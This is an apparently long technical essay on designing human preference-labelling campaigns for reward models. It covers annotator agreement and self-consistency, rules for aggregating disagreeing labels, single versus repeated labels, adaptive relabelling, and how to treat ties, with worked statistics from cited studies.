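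The model also assumes that all items are equally difficult, and Stiennon and colleagues' figures show that they weren't. In an extreme case, where 44% of items were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, two labelers would still agree 72% of the time. But a majority of three would agree with researchers no more often than one labeler does, because extra votes don't help on a coin toss. The rise to 77% is evidence against this. A milder mixture fits better. If two labelers agree on 83% of the easier half of items and 61% of the harder half, the overall rate is 72% and the majority's agreement with researchers is 77%. The team gives no margin of error for the rise from 72% to 77%, so the last percentage point is weak evidence.

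### Finding contested items

A disagreement is only weak evidence that an item divides people. In the milder mixture, half of all items are hard, compared with 70% of the items on which two labelers disagree. The other 30% are easier items on which one labeler happened to choose differently. Two labelers also agree on most of the hard items, so most of those would go unnoticed.

The format of the question matters too. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference dataset. Two students labeled each pair. In one round, the students chose the better answer or "no preference" and stated how large the difference was. In another, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

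When choosing between answers, two students gave the same response 59% of the time. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. On 13% of pairs, the students were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The researchers took this as a sign of ambiguity. They applied a similar test to the separate ratings and found that the two sets of ambiguous items overlapped little, scoring 0.25 on a measure where 1 means identical sets. They concluded that ambiguity depends more on the format and the annotators than on the item.

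That conclusion may go too far, because two labels identify contested items so unreliably that even two rounds in the same format might have overlapped only a little. The study didn't repeat either format to check. Chance alone would have produced a score of roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so some items probably were harder in both formats. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that the prompts annotators disagreed on in one round are inherently controversial.

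The researchers also added the choices implied by the separate ratings to the original labels, giving four labels per pair. Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on the ambiguous pairs and fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on the other pairs. Any new labels would tend to have this effect, because the researchers had sorted the pairs by how well the first two labels matched, which was partly due to chance.

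Students' choices between answers matched the choices implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' choices matched each other. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent.

### Asking the same person again

Asking someone to judge the same item twice tests how consistent their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 points, and the five-point scale let participants move to "about the same" instead of choosing the other answer. Choices first labeled "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers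 tested their models only on the "much better" labels, which gives clearer results but leaves out the close calls.

Attentive annotators can still change their ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the changes, because annotators gave the highest similarity score in 46 of the 48 cases where the two answers were identical.

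Unless annotators remember their earlier choices, two of them can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. If annotators agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, then 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement would occur even if everyone had the same taste. The remaining 8 reflect lasting differences in taste or in how people read the instructions, which double annotation alone can't separate.

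Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a preference. They draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The researchers compared the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts. The scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) from PRISM and in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are.

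The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper reports a rate of about 55% on a far larger set of pairs. The researchers matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, but PRISM participants rated several models' answers to the same prompt. Many pairs in the larger set may therefore contain answers of different quality, which can receive different scores without contradiction.

A stricter search found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers attribute 25 of the cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often,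 because the search picked out only reversals. The causes are the researchers' interpretation. Someone who scores a greeting relative to the others on the screen might sensibly change its score when the others change.

The evidence from PluriHarms comes from seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and on these 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person rated one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the other at 0. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference in the wording.

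Self-consistency, like agreement between annotators, doesn't make labels valid. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 50 research papers twice. The model reproduced its own judgements more closely than the people did, but the researchers warn that it may have repeated the same bias both times.

To measure annotators' self-consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items after the first showing and in another session if possible. A 5% repeat rate on 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at those rates requires each annotator to label about 190 to 400 items. Under a cap of 100 items, repeats can show how consistent the pool is but not which annotators are inconsistent. Even with 20 repeats, the standard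 error on one person's consistency rate is about 10 percentage points.

### Rules for handling disagreement

When two labels on an item differ, the organiser can keep both, drop the item, or ask a third annotator to decide. Campaigns that collect more labels from the start can also keep only the labels that agree best. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. The table shows how each rule changes the apparent preference and the score difference that a Bradley–Terry model would fit.

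| Rule | Items kept | Share for A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both labels | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Drop items with disagreement | 58% | 84% | 1.69 |
| Let a third annotator decide | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Take the majority of five | 100% | 84% | 1.64 |

If the 30% who chose B did so by mistake, a larger difference between the two outputs is closer to the truth. If they have different tastes, keeping both labels is the only way to record the public's preference correctly.

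When two labels on an item disagree, keeping both pulls the fitted difference between the responses' scores towards zero, which is right if people are evenly divided on the item. Keeping both labels made the MultiPref reward model less confident on ties, but contradictory pairs also carry a risk, as the early Skywork experiments showed.

Dropping items on which two annotators disagree leaves too many easy comparisons in the dataset, because two annotators will differ on 42% of items with a 70–30 split but only 18% of those with a 90–10 split. Dropping them also exactly doubles the fitted difference between outputs A and B, whatever the split, because the odds of two votes for A rather than two for B are the square of the odds of a single vote for A rather than B. Dsouza and Kovatchev favour dropping the most contested pairs and report that kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when they did, but such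 filtering raises kappa even if the remaining labels are no better.

Calling a third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with fewer labels. Unless the organiser also records the vote count, a 2–1 decision looks the same as a unanimous one. Some campaigns might prefer to send disputed items to a single expert. This makes sense for factual questions. In the independent-error example, an expert who is right on 95% of disputed items would raise overall accuracy from 83% to 96%. On matters of taste, however, one person would decide 28% of the dataset, even if the number of items per ordinary annotator were capped.

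For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA kept only the three closest labels on each item and rounded their average. If five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the result was −2, meaning that the first answer is better. The 2 and the 3 were discarded, although the annotator who gave the 3 found the second answer much better. If only three people labeled an item and gave −1, −1 and 1, the average rounded to zero and NVIDIA did not train the reward model on the item, even though two of the three preferred the first answer.

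Wang and colleagues required the three closest labels on an item to span at most two points. They also removed every item that at least one annotator had marked "neither response is valid". If 10% of annotators would mark a given item this way, the item has a 27% chance of removal with three labels and a 41% chance with five.

Whether two conflicting labels fall within the two-point limit depends on how strongly the annotators state their preferences. Labels of −1 and 1 can both be kept, while −2 and 2 can't, although in each case the annotators prefer different answers. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from Scale AI mostly gave labels near −2 or 2, whereas those from the translation company Translated, who handled the multilingual items, gave more labels close to zero. They suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier.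 Disagreements about which answer was better were therefore more likely to stay within the limit in the multilingual items than in those Scale AI handled.

Organisers can also filter out individual labels or annotators. Stiennon and colleagues tried both, and it generally made their reward model less accurate or didn't help. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labelers with poor agreement rates brought no improvement. A rough calculation suggests why. If errors are independent, the information in a label is proportional to (2p − 1)², so a label from someone who is right 65% of the time carries about a fifth as much information as one from someone who is right 83% of the time. But in a campaign with one label per item, discarding even a poor label means losing the item. The result comes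 from trained labelers judging summaries in 2020, and it wouldn't extend to people who click at random, whose labels contain no information.

Filtering annotators by consistency can also change the results. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this to mean that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements.

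Their measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated items. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about privacy will therefore count as less consistent than one who rates them all as harmful. Removing such annotators would change which view of harm the data reflects. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

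### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Even when annotators agree on the better answer, the label doesn't record whether the other one was also good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia, where the right answer can depend on a person's region and background. Asked when the country became independent, a model might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. If a campaign records only one winner, the other date counts as worse.

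In one study, 20 participants judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three answers and three participants per prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more participants. On 23 prompts, more than one answer had unanimous approval. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. Keeping only the most accepted answer would therefore have discarded others with majority support.

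The headline figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, and about 18% would have had several with unanimous support, close to the observed 21%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the losing answers had merit. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they valued both a pragmatic answer and one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

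The study also did not use the usual preference task or train a reward model. Someone can find two answers acceptable and still prefer one, so a forced choice between them is valid but incomplete. A Bradley–Terry model can still retain some information about the losing answer, since it gives similar scores to two answers that win about equally often. The loss of information is greatest when an organiser reduces each item to a single winner before training. Extra votes on which answer is better won't show whether the losing answer was acceptable, so an organiser who needs to know that can ask it separately.

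## More items or more labels per item

An organiser who can pay for 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 items once, 6,000 items twice or 4,000 items three times, so collecting more labels per item means covering fewer items. OpenAI's summarisation team mostly collected one label per item, while NVIDIA collected three to five for HelpSteer3-Preference.

The better choice depends on what the labels are for. A reward model learns from many items together, so errors on individual items can average out. Test data may be used to find which of two models is better or to measure how evenly people are split on each item, and these uses need very different numbers of labels.

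### What a training label is worth

For training, a simple calculation favours single labels. In the earlier model, annotators err independently and are right with probability p. Their errors multiply the average signal in a label by 2p − 1, which is 1 when p = 1 and 0 when p = 0.5. Halving the signal quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, so the information in a label is proportional to (2p − 1)².

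The table applies this rule with p = 0.83, the accuracy consistent with the 72% agreement rate among OpenAI's labelers. An item with a perfectly reliable label counts as 1.

| Design | Items kept | Accuracy of the result | Information per item | Information per label paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 100% | 83% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two labels, disagreements dropped | 72% | 96% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
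| Majority of three | 100% | 92% | 0.72 | 0.24 |

With 12,000 labels, labelling each item once gives as much information as about 5,300 perfectly labelled items. Double annotation gives as much as about 3,700, or 0.31 per label, and taking the majority of three labels gives as much as about 2,900, or 0.24 per label. Keeping both labels when two annotators disagree leaves the figure for double annotation at 0.31, because the contradictory labels cancel out. Recording whether each vote of three was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the figure for majorities only to 0.25.

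The calculation so far assumes items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as c labels, one label yields 0.44 / (c + 1) per unit of money and a majority of three yields 0.72 / (c + 3). Two labels beat one when c is above about 1.6, and three beat one when c is above about 2.1.

Most preference campaigns probably fall well below these thresholds. Prompts from public collections are free, and a model can answer them for much less than an annotator charges to compare the answers. In the WebGPT campaign, where a comparison took about 10 minutes, three labels per item would have been worth it only if preparing an item cost at least as much as 21 minutes of an annotator's time. Preparation could cost that much if specialists write the prompts. If a doctor spends half an hour writing a case that equally paid colleagues each judge in ten minutes, two labels give about 11% more information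 for the money than one.

Annotator accuracy also affects the choice. Three labels per item are better than one if obtaining an item costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a label when annotators are right 65% of the time, or about 9 times as much when they are right 95% of the time. Relabelling therefore makes most sense when annotators are often wrong and items are expensive compared with labels.

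This simplified calculation assumes that all annotators are equally accurate on all items, that they err independently, and that the organiser can always find more items of the same kind. It also assumes that each item reveals only a little about the general pattern the model has to learn, and that the model averages out errors instead of memorising them. Experiments have mainly tested this last assumption.

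### Experiments on relabelling

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, took 12 standard datasets, hid the true labels and generated noisy ones with a chosen accuracy. They trained decision trees on the noisy labels and tested the trees on held-out items with true labels.

On a mushroom dataset, they compared buying new items with buying more labels for existing ones, treating items as free. New items worked better with 50 existing items and 80% label accuracy, but more labels worked better with 100 existing items and 60% accuracy. The simple rule gets the second case wrong because it favours new items whenever accuracy is above 50%.

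Sheng and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the learning curve. A model improves quickly with each new item at first, but the curve later flattens, and cleaner labels can then help more than additional items with noisy labels. A decision tree may also memorise wrong labels.

The team compared one label per item with five in a case where an item cost as much as three labels. When labels were 60% accurate, five per item gave better models for the same money on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The simple rule also predicts this, since it gives 0.017 units of information per unit of cost for five labels and 0.010 for one.

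Labels that are only 60% accurate are much worse than those in the campaigns described so far, since two annotators with that accuracy would agree on just 52% of items. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) also found that relabelling became more important as noise was added to a dataset of handwritten digits. Neither result is a strong reason to relabel when agreement is above 70%.

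Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 study in which single labels on more items worked better than several labels on fewer items for fine-tuning language models under realistic noise. It also cites work in which the benefit of relabelling varied with the subject and the learning algorithm's settings.

### Finding unreliable annotators without double annotation

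One argument for double annotation is that it shows which annotators are unreliable. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, show that an organiser can also learn this from single labels. Their method has four steps:

- train a model on the raw labels;
- compare each annotator's labels with the model's predictions;
- estimate from this how often each annotator errs;
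- retrain the model with weights that reflect those estimates.

An annotator who clicks at random will match the model's predictions less often than a careful one. In the experiments, two rounds of training were enough for a substantial improvement.

According to the team's theory, labelling each item once is the best use of a fixed budget if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The OpenAI labelers' estimated 83% is barely above this, but the cutoff is only a rough guide because it comes from an upper limit on the model's error. In experiments, single labels remained best with much less accurate annotators. For 100 annotators, the theorem also requires tens of thousands of labels from each, whereas the experiments used about 500 to 1,200.

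In one experiment, only one simulated worker in five knew the answers, and the rest guessed among ten types of image. The team's method gave the best results with one label per image. But with an older method, which estimates workers' accuracy from the labels alone, models improved as labels per image rose from one to five, even though this meant fewer images were labeled.

The team also used real annotations from MS-COCO, a collection of images in which workers had marked the objects. With the total fixed at 35,000 annotations, one per image again worked best.

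The method works less well for preference data. It requires a record of who gave each label, and a low cap on items per annotator makes the estimates rough. It also treats disagreement with the model as error, so it penalises careful annotators with minority tastes, as filtering by agreement does.

### Training on several labels

Organisers with several labels per item must decide whether to combine them before training. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares a model trained on every label with one trained on majority votes. In the paper's theory, all annotators judge items by the same underlying score, and noise depends only on how far that score is from zero.

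If the model describes this process correctly and each item has K labels, the variance of the model's errors falls roughly as 1/K when it trains on every label, but only as 1/√K when it trains only on each item's majority label. Training on majority labels also makes the model overconfident, because it learns how often a majority of K people would choose an answer rather than how often one person would. It therefore overestimates differences in score by a factor that grows roughly with √K.

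Majority votes have an advantage when the model's assumptions about how people judge are wrong, for example because it leaves out differences between annotators. As K grows, the model trained on all labels then stops getting better at identifying the preferred answer, while the one trained on majority votes keeps improving slowly. Dorner and Hardt report a related finding from *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) that keeping labels separate worked better when disagreement was common.

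For reward models, these results, like those from MultiPref, support training on the individual labels, especially when tastes differ.

Cheng and colleagues also seem to contradict the simple rule about single labels. When their model is correct, the error depends only on the total number of labels, N × K, so a second label on an old item is worth as much as a label on a new one. The results differ because in their theory the score explains everything systematic about an item, and annotators' labels are independent once the score is known, whereas in the simple rule each item has its own correct answer, which follows the general pattern only loosely. Two labels on the same item then partly repeat each other.

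Real items are probably somewhere in between. Two answers may differ in a detail that every annotator notices but the reward model cannot represent. In both calculations, spreading the labels over more items does at least as well as collecting more labels per item, as long as items are free.

### Choosing the better of two models

Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting extra labels per item for a test set is usually wasteful when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers. Test sets often get more labels per item than training sets because errors in a test seem more harmful. The result covers reward models, which can act as classifiers that choose answer A or B.

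They define the correct answer as the one that most of the crowd would choose. Each label is correct with probability q, and one classifier is more accurate than the other by a small margin. With single labels, the expected gap between their test scores shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1. A majority of three is correct with a higher probability M, so the gap is larger by a factor of

(2M − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q)

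This factor is never more than 1.5, and at q = 0.83 it is only 1.28. Spreading the same labels over three times as many items makes the comparison more precise by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The training calculation used the squares of these same two factors.

This comparison relies on rough limits on the chance of picking the wrong classifier, so it isn't a proof. The formal theorem holds for large enough budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of values by computer, and single labels were best in every one.

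They list some exceptions, including when items are expensive to obtain, as with training, and when the organiser needs a classifier's true accuracy and not just a ranking. If labels are 83% accurate and err independently of the models, a reward model that is right 80% of the time will score about 70%, and one that is right 85% of the time will score about 73%. The ranking is correct, but both scores are too low.

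Single labels can also fail if annotators' errors favour the worse model. This could easily happen in preference annotation, for example if both the annotators and the worse reward model favour long answers. Extra labels help if most annotators still get these items right, but not if most of them make the same error.

Dorner and Hardt prove their theorem only for labels with two possible answers and leave the case with more categories open, so the theorem doesn't cover a test that also lets annotators call a tie. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find ambiguous instructions and poorly matched annotators, and then collecting one label per item on the large test set.

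### The simulations in *Forest vs Tree*

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that reliable evaluation often needs more than ten labels per item. They simulated evaluations with 100 to 50,000 labels in total and 1 to 500 labels per item.

For each simulated item, the program draws a split of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and then draws K human labels from it. Model A's K responses come from the same split, so it matches the human population by design. Model B's responses come from a split mixed with some noise. The program repeats this 1,000 times and checks how often a test of that size would distinguish A's advantage from chance.

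The researchers fitted the splits to five sets of real labels. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments, DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, and D3code contains 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries. The other two come from different questions about 2,000 job-related tweets.

They compared the models with four metrics:

- accuracy, the share of items on which the model's most common response matches people's most common label;
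- total variation, the difference between the model's and people's shares for each category, added up;
- wins, the number of items on which one model has a smaller total variation than the other;
- KL divergence, another measure of distance between two sets of shares, which penalises a model heavily for almost never giving a response that people often give.

The table shows the fewest labels that separated the models at the 5% significance level when 30% of model B's split was noise. The number in brackets is the K that gave the clearest result with that many labels.

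| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

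On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one metric. No metric needed fewer labels than total variation on any dataset, and total variation always did best with far more than 10 labels per item. Accuracy did best with one or two labels per item on four of the five datasets. The exception was the third question about jobs, which had 12 categories.

These results are of limited use for planning a campaign. The best test for Toxicity with 1,000 labels uses 120 per item, so it has only about eight items. For the third jobs question, the best test by KL divergence has one item with 500 labels. So few items are enough in the simulation because the fitted items all have nearly the same split of opinion, with each category's share typically varying by less than half a percentage point. A real language model may do well on one topic and badly on another, and a test with eight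 items would miss most such differences.

The preference for a high K also depends on how one judges reliability. The confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with K between 1 and 8 on all five datasets. This weakens the case for dozens of labels per item, although interval width isn't the only consideration, since the difference between the models also grew with K. Pandita and colleagues also say they tried only one kind of noise and have not confirmed the results with newly collected labels.

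Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They add that more items work better than more raters when the goal is to match the majority's answer.

### Majorities and splits

*Forest vs Tree* and *Don't Label Twice* therefore largely agree about accuracy, which measures only whether a model matches the majority. Each item gives a small piece of evidence about accuracy, so more items give more evidence. The studies seem to conflict because *Forest vs Tree* also examines whether a model reproduces how people divide on an item, which a single label cannot show.

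Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. One reward model predicts 70% and another predicts 95%. The first model's total variation from the true split is 0 and the second's is 0.5. With only one label, however, the observed split is either 100% for A or 100% for B. The first model's average total variation is then 0.84 and the second's is 0.64, so the overconfident model appears better. Adding more items with single labels will not correct this.

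A different metric can sometimes solve the problem without more labels per item. Over many single labels, the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models averages 0.61 for the model that predicts 70% and 0.93 for the one that predicts 95%, so the first model correctly scores better. An organiser who wants to know whether a reward model's probabilities are right on average can therefore collect one label per item.

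The organiser needs many labels per item to measure how people split on particular items, for example to find out which prompts divide them. If 70% of the pool would choose one answer, the standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with five labels and 9 with 25. Even 25 labels can't reliably distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one.

### Twenty-five labels per item

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose more labels per item over more items for Infinity-Chat. The dataset contains 26,070 requests that real chatbot users made and that allow many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The team collected 31,250 human annotations by having 25 people label each of 1,250 examples. Some annotators rated single answers and others chose between two.

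The researchers used entropy to measure disagreement on comparisons. Entropy is zero when all annotators give the same label and highest when they divide evenly among the options. It was high on average but varied widely between items. With only one or two labels per item, the researchers could not have told an evenly divided item from one with a clear favourite.

They found that reward models and language model judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided annotators, even when overall quality was comparable. MultiPref's reward models had a similar weakness. Some of the gap could come from the human ratings, since an average of 25 ratings is less certain when the raters disagree. The size of the problem also depends on the prompts. The team chose requests with no single right answer, and requests for facts or working code would probably divide people less.

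Collecting this many labels per item makes sense for a test set meant to show where a model ignores differences in taste, but it is harder to justify for a whole training set. If 70% of people prefer concise answers to a certain kind of request, single labels from randomly assigned annotators on many such requests will also split about 70–30, and a reward model can learn that split from them. The model can't learn it if each item is unlike the others or if it lacks the information to recognise what they have in common.

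### Extra labels for selected items

An organiser can collect more labels for some items than for others. The simplest selective design collects two labels and asks for a third only if they differ. This gives the same result as a majority of three, and with annotators who are right 83% of the time it needs an average of 2.28 labels per item. It yields 0.32 units of information per label, compared with 0.24 for three labels on every item and 0.44 for single labels. It beats single labelling once an item costs more than about 1.0 labels, whereas three labels on every item do so only above 2.1. Dorner and Hardt say this design could make repeated labelling more competitive in tests, though it is harder to analyse.

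A more general design adds labels to each item until the organiser is confident enough in the answer. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests this in simulations with ten labelers and a budget of 15,000 labels. Stopping early on clear items let the same budget cover roughly 23% to 50% more items, depending on how accurate the labelers were.

Rules of this kind can waste labels if they send extra labels to the items with the most mixed votes. Sheng and colleagues tried this first, and in the long run it did worse than giving every item the same number of labels. An item with 600 votes for A and 400 for B will always look mixed, although the majority is no longer in doubt. An item with three votes for A and none for B never gets another label, although a unanimous vote of three is wrong 23% of the time when each annotator is right 60% of the time.

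The team's better rule estimates the probability that the current majority is wrong. It begins by treating every possible split of opinion as equally likely. After a 2–1 vote, the probability is 31%. After a 3–0 vote it is 6%, and after a 600–400 vote it is practically zero. A second rule uses the disagreement or uncertainty of trained models to find items that need attention, and a third combines both. With labels that were 60% accurate, the trained models averaged these accuracies over the 12 datasets:

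| Where the extra labels go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All items equally | 73.7% |
| Items with uncertain votes | 76.4% |
| Items on which the models are uncertain | 78.8% |
| Items that are uncertain on both counts | 79.5% |

The combined rule beat equal treatment on all 12 datasets. The rule based only on the models did slightly worse than equal treatment on two of them, so a model's uncertainty is not reliable on its own.

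These rules assume that every item has a correct answer. Where tastes differ, much of the budget can go to items that have none. If an organiser adds labels until one answer leads by three votes, an item with a 90–10 split takes 3.7 labels on average, while an evenly divided item takes 9. The winning answer on the evenly divided item is random, but its three-vote lead makes the item look settled. A limit on labels per item controls the cost, and saving the full vote count at least shows that the vote was close. If every label becomes a training example, the organiser should also give each item equal total weight, or the contested items will dominate the training data.

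Organisers can also use selection to divide work between people and language models. In the arrangement Lambert describes, models label most items and people label the difficult ones. If the labelling model also selects the difficult items, people may not see the ones it labels wrongly with high confidence. For example, a model that is biased towards long answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer than the other, and people would then never see those items.

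A random check can reveal this. Suppose the model labels 8,000 of 10,000 items and people label the other 2,000. Sending people 400 randomly chosen items from the model's share would raise the number of human labels by 20%. If the model agrees with people on about 80% of these items, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points. The organiser should compare the rate with how often two people agree on the same items, and check whether the model's disagreements with people mostly favour the longer answer.

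## Skips, ties and "don't know" answers

The calculations so far assume that everyone who receives an item picks one of its two answers. But annotators may also call the answers equal, reject both, say they can't judge, or close the page. All of these leave the item without a winner, but they have different causes, and the organiser should handle them differently.

| What the annotator does | What the organiser learns | Sensible next step |
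|---|---|---|
| Marks a tie | The answers are about equally good | Keep it as a label |
| Marks both answers as bad | Neither answer is acceptable | Keep it as a label and record the failure |
| Chooses "don't know" | This annotator can't judge the item | Offer it to someone else, perhaps a specialist |
| Skips without a reason | Only that this annotator gave no judgement | Offer it to someone else |
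| Reports a fault | The item may be broken, for example because text is missing | Repair or withdraw it |
| Leaves the task | This annotator has stopped working | Offer the remaining items to others |

A tie is evidence that two answers deserve similar scores, while "don't know" gives no evidence about their scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) separated the two in an early experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" answers out of the training data.

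The instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum, distinguished ties from "can't tell" answers. Contractors were to mark a tie if the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, but "can't tell" was often the right answer if it had swung off the side of the screen. The average comparison took only three to five seconds, so the extra options can't have added much time.

### One button with several meanings

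*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages and used one button, "both are equal", for most of these cases. The only other options were "response 1" and "response 2". Three annotators judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers on a smartphone. They worked for Karya, a data company that employs many people from rural and marginalised communities in India.

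The instructions told annotators to use the "both are equal" button only if necessary, when they couldn't analyse the answers or when both were garbage. If both answers were good, annotators had to pick the better one, so those who followed the instructions would rarely have used the button to record a tie between good answers.

The researchers then took the majority of the three labels and counted the item as a tie if all three differed. If 40% of annotators prefer each answer and 20% press "equal", three annotators will all choose differently 19% of the time, and at least two will press "equal" 10% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of the ties on such items would therefore come from disagreement rather than from a majority pressing "equal".

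"Equal" labels from people who can't judge an item make models look more alike, as random clicks do. If 80% of the annotators who understand an item prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B, the fitted Bradley–Terry difference is 1.39. If a quarter of all annotators don't understand the item and press "equal", and each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A's share falls to 72.5% and the difference to 0.97.

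This may have affected one of the study's comparisons. Watts and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs, and the models generally got higher ratings from its labels than from people's. Both sets of ratings give Llama-2 7B, one of the weakest models, 800 points, so lower ratings elsewhere mostly mean smaller gaps. In Marathi, for example, GPT-4o received 1,416 points from people and 1,845 from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that language models choose fewer ties because they are more decisive. But GPT-4's instructions offered the third option only for answers that were equally good or both bad, and did not mention being unable to judge, which could explain some of the difference.

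After a campaign, an organiser can combine the answers from separate buttons but can't separate the different meanings of answers given with one button. Karya's annotators did record a spoken reason of 20 to 35 seconds for each choice, so someone could in principle listen to find out what each "equal" meant. Another task in the same project, where annotators rated single answers, had a separate checkbox for gibberish, which would have been useful for the comparisons too.

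### Ties in a Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, so an organiser who collects ties must drop them, split them between the two answers or extend the formula. If 100 people judge one pair of answers, and 40 choose A, 10 choose B and 50 mark a tie, the three methods give different results.

Dropping the ties leaves 40 votes against 10, which gives a fitted difference of ln(4) = 1.39. The difference would be the same if 80 people had chosen A, 20 had chosen B and nobody had been undecided.

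Counting each tie as half a vote for A and half for B, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives 65 votes against 35 and a score difference of 0.62. The training penalty for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, so every tie moves the two scores closer together.

An extension known as the Davidson model makes the tie a third outcome. If d is the difference r_A − r_B, then

P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

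P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The probability for B is the same as for A with the sign of d reversed. ν describes how readily annotators mark ties, and ν = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With ν = 0.5, annotators mark a tie 20% of the time when the scores are equal and 14% of the time when they differ by 2. The organiser estimates one ν for the whole campaign. If the estimate is 0.5, the fitted difference for the pair in the example is 0.78. The many ties still suggest that A and B are close in quality, but a tie no longer counts as half a vote for the loser.

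All three methods rank A above B, so the choice affects the size of the difference a reward model learns more than which answer it scores higher. Dropping ties removes the clearest examples of answers that should receive the same score. In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced people with a program that used the true score of each clip. In some Atari games, both clips often scored zero, so the program marked a tie. They note that such ties still provide significant information as long as they aren't too common.

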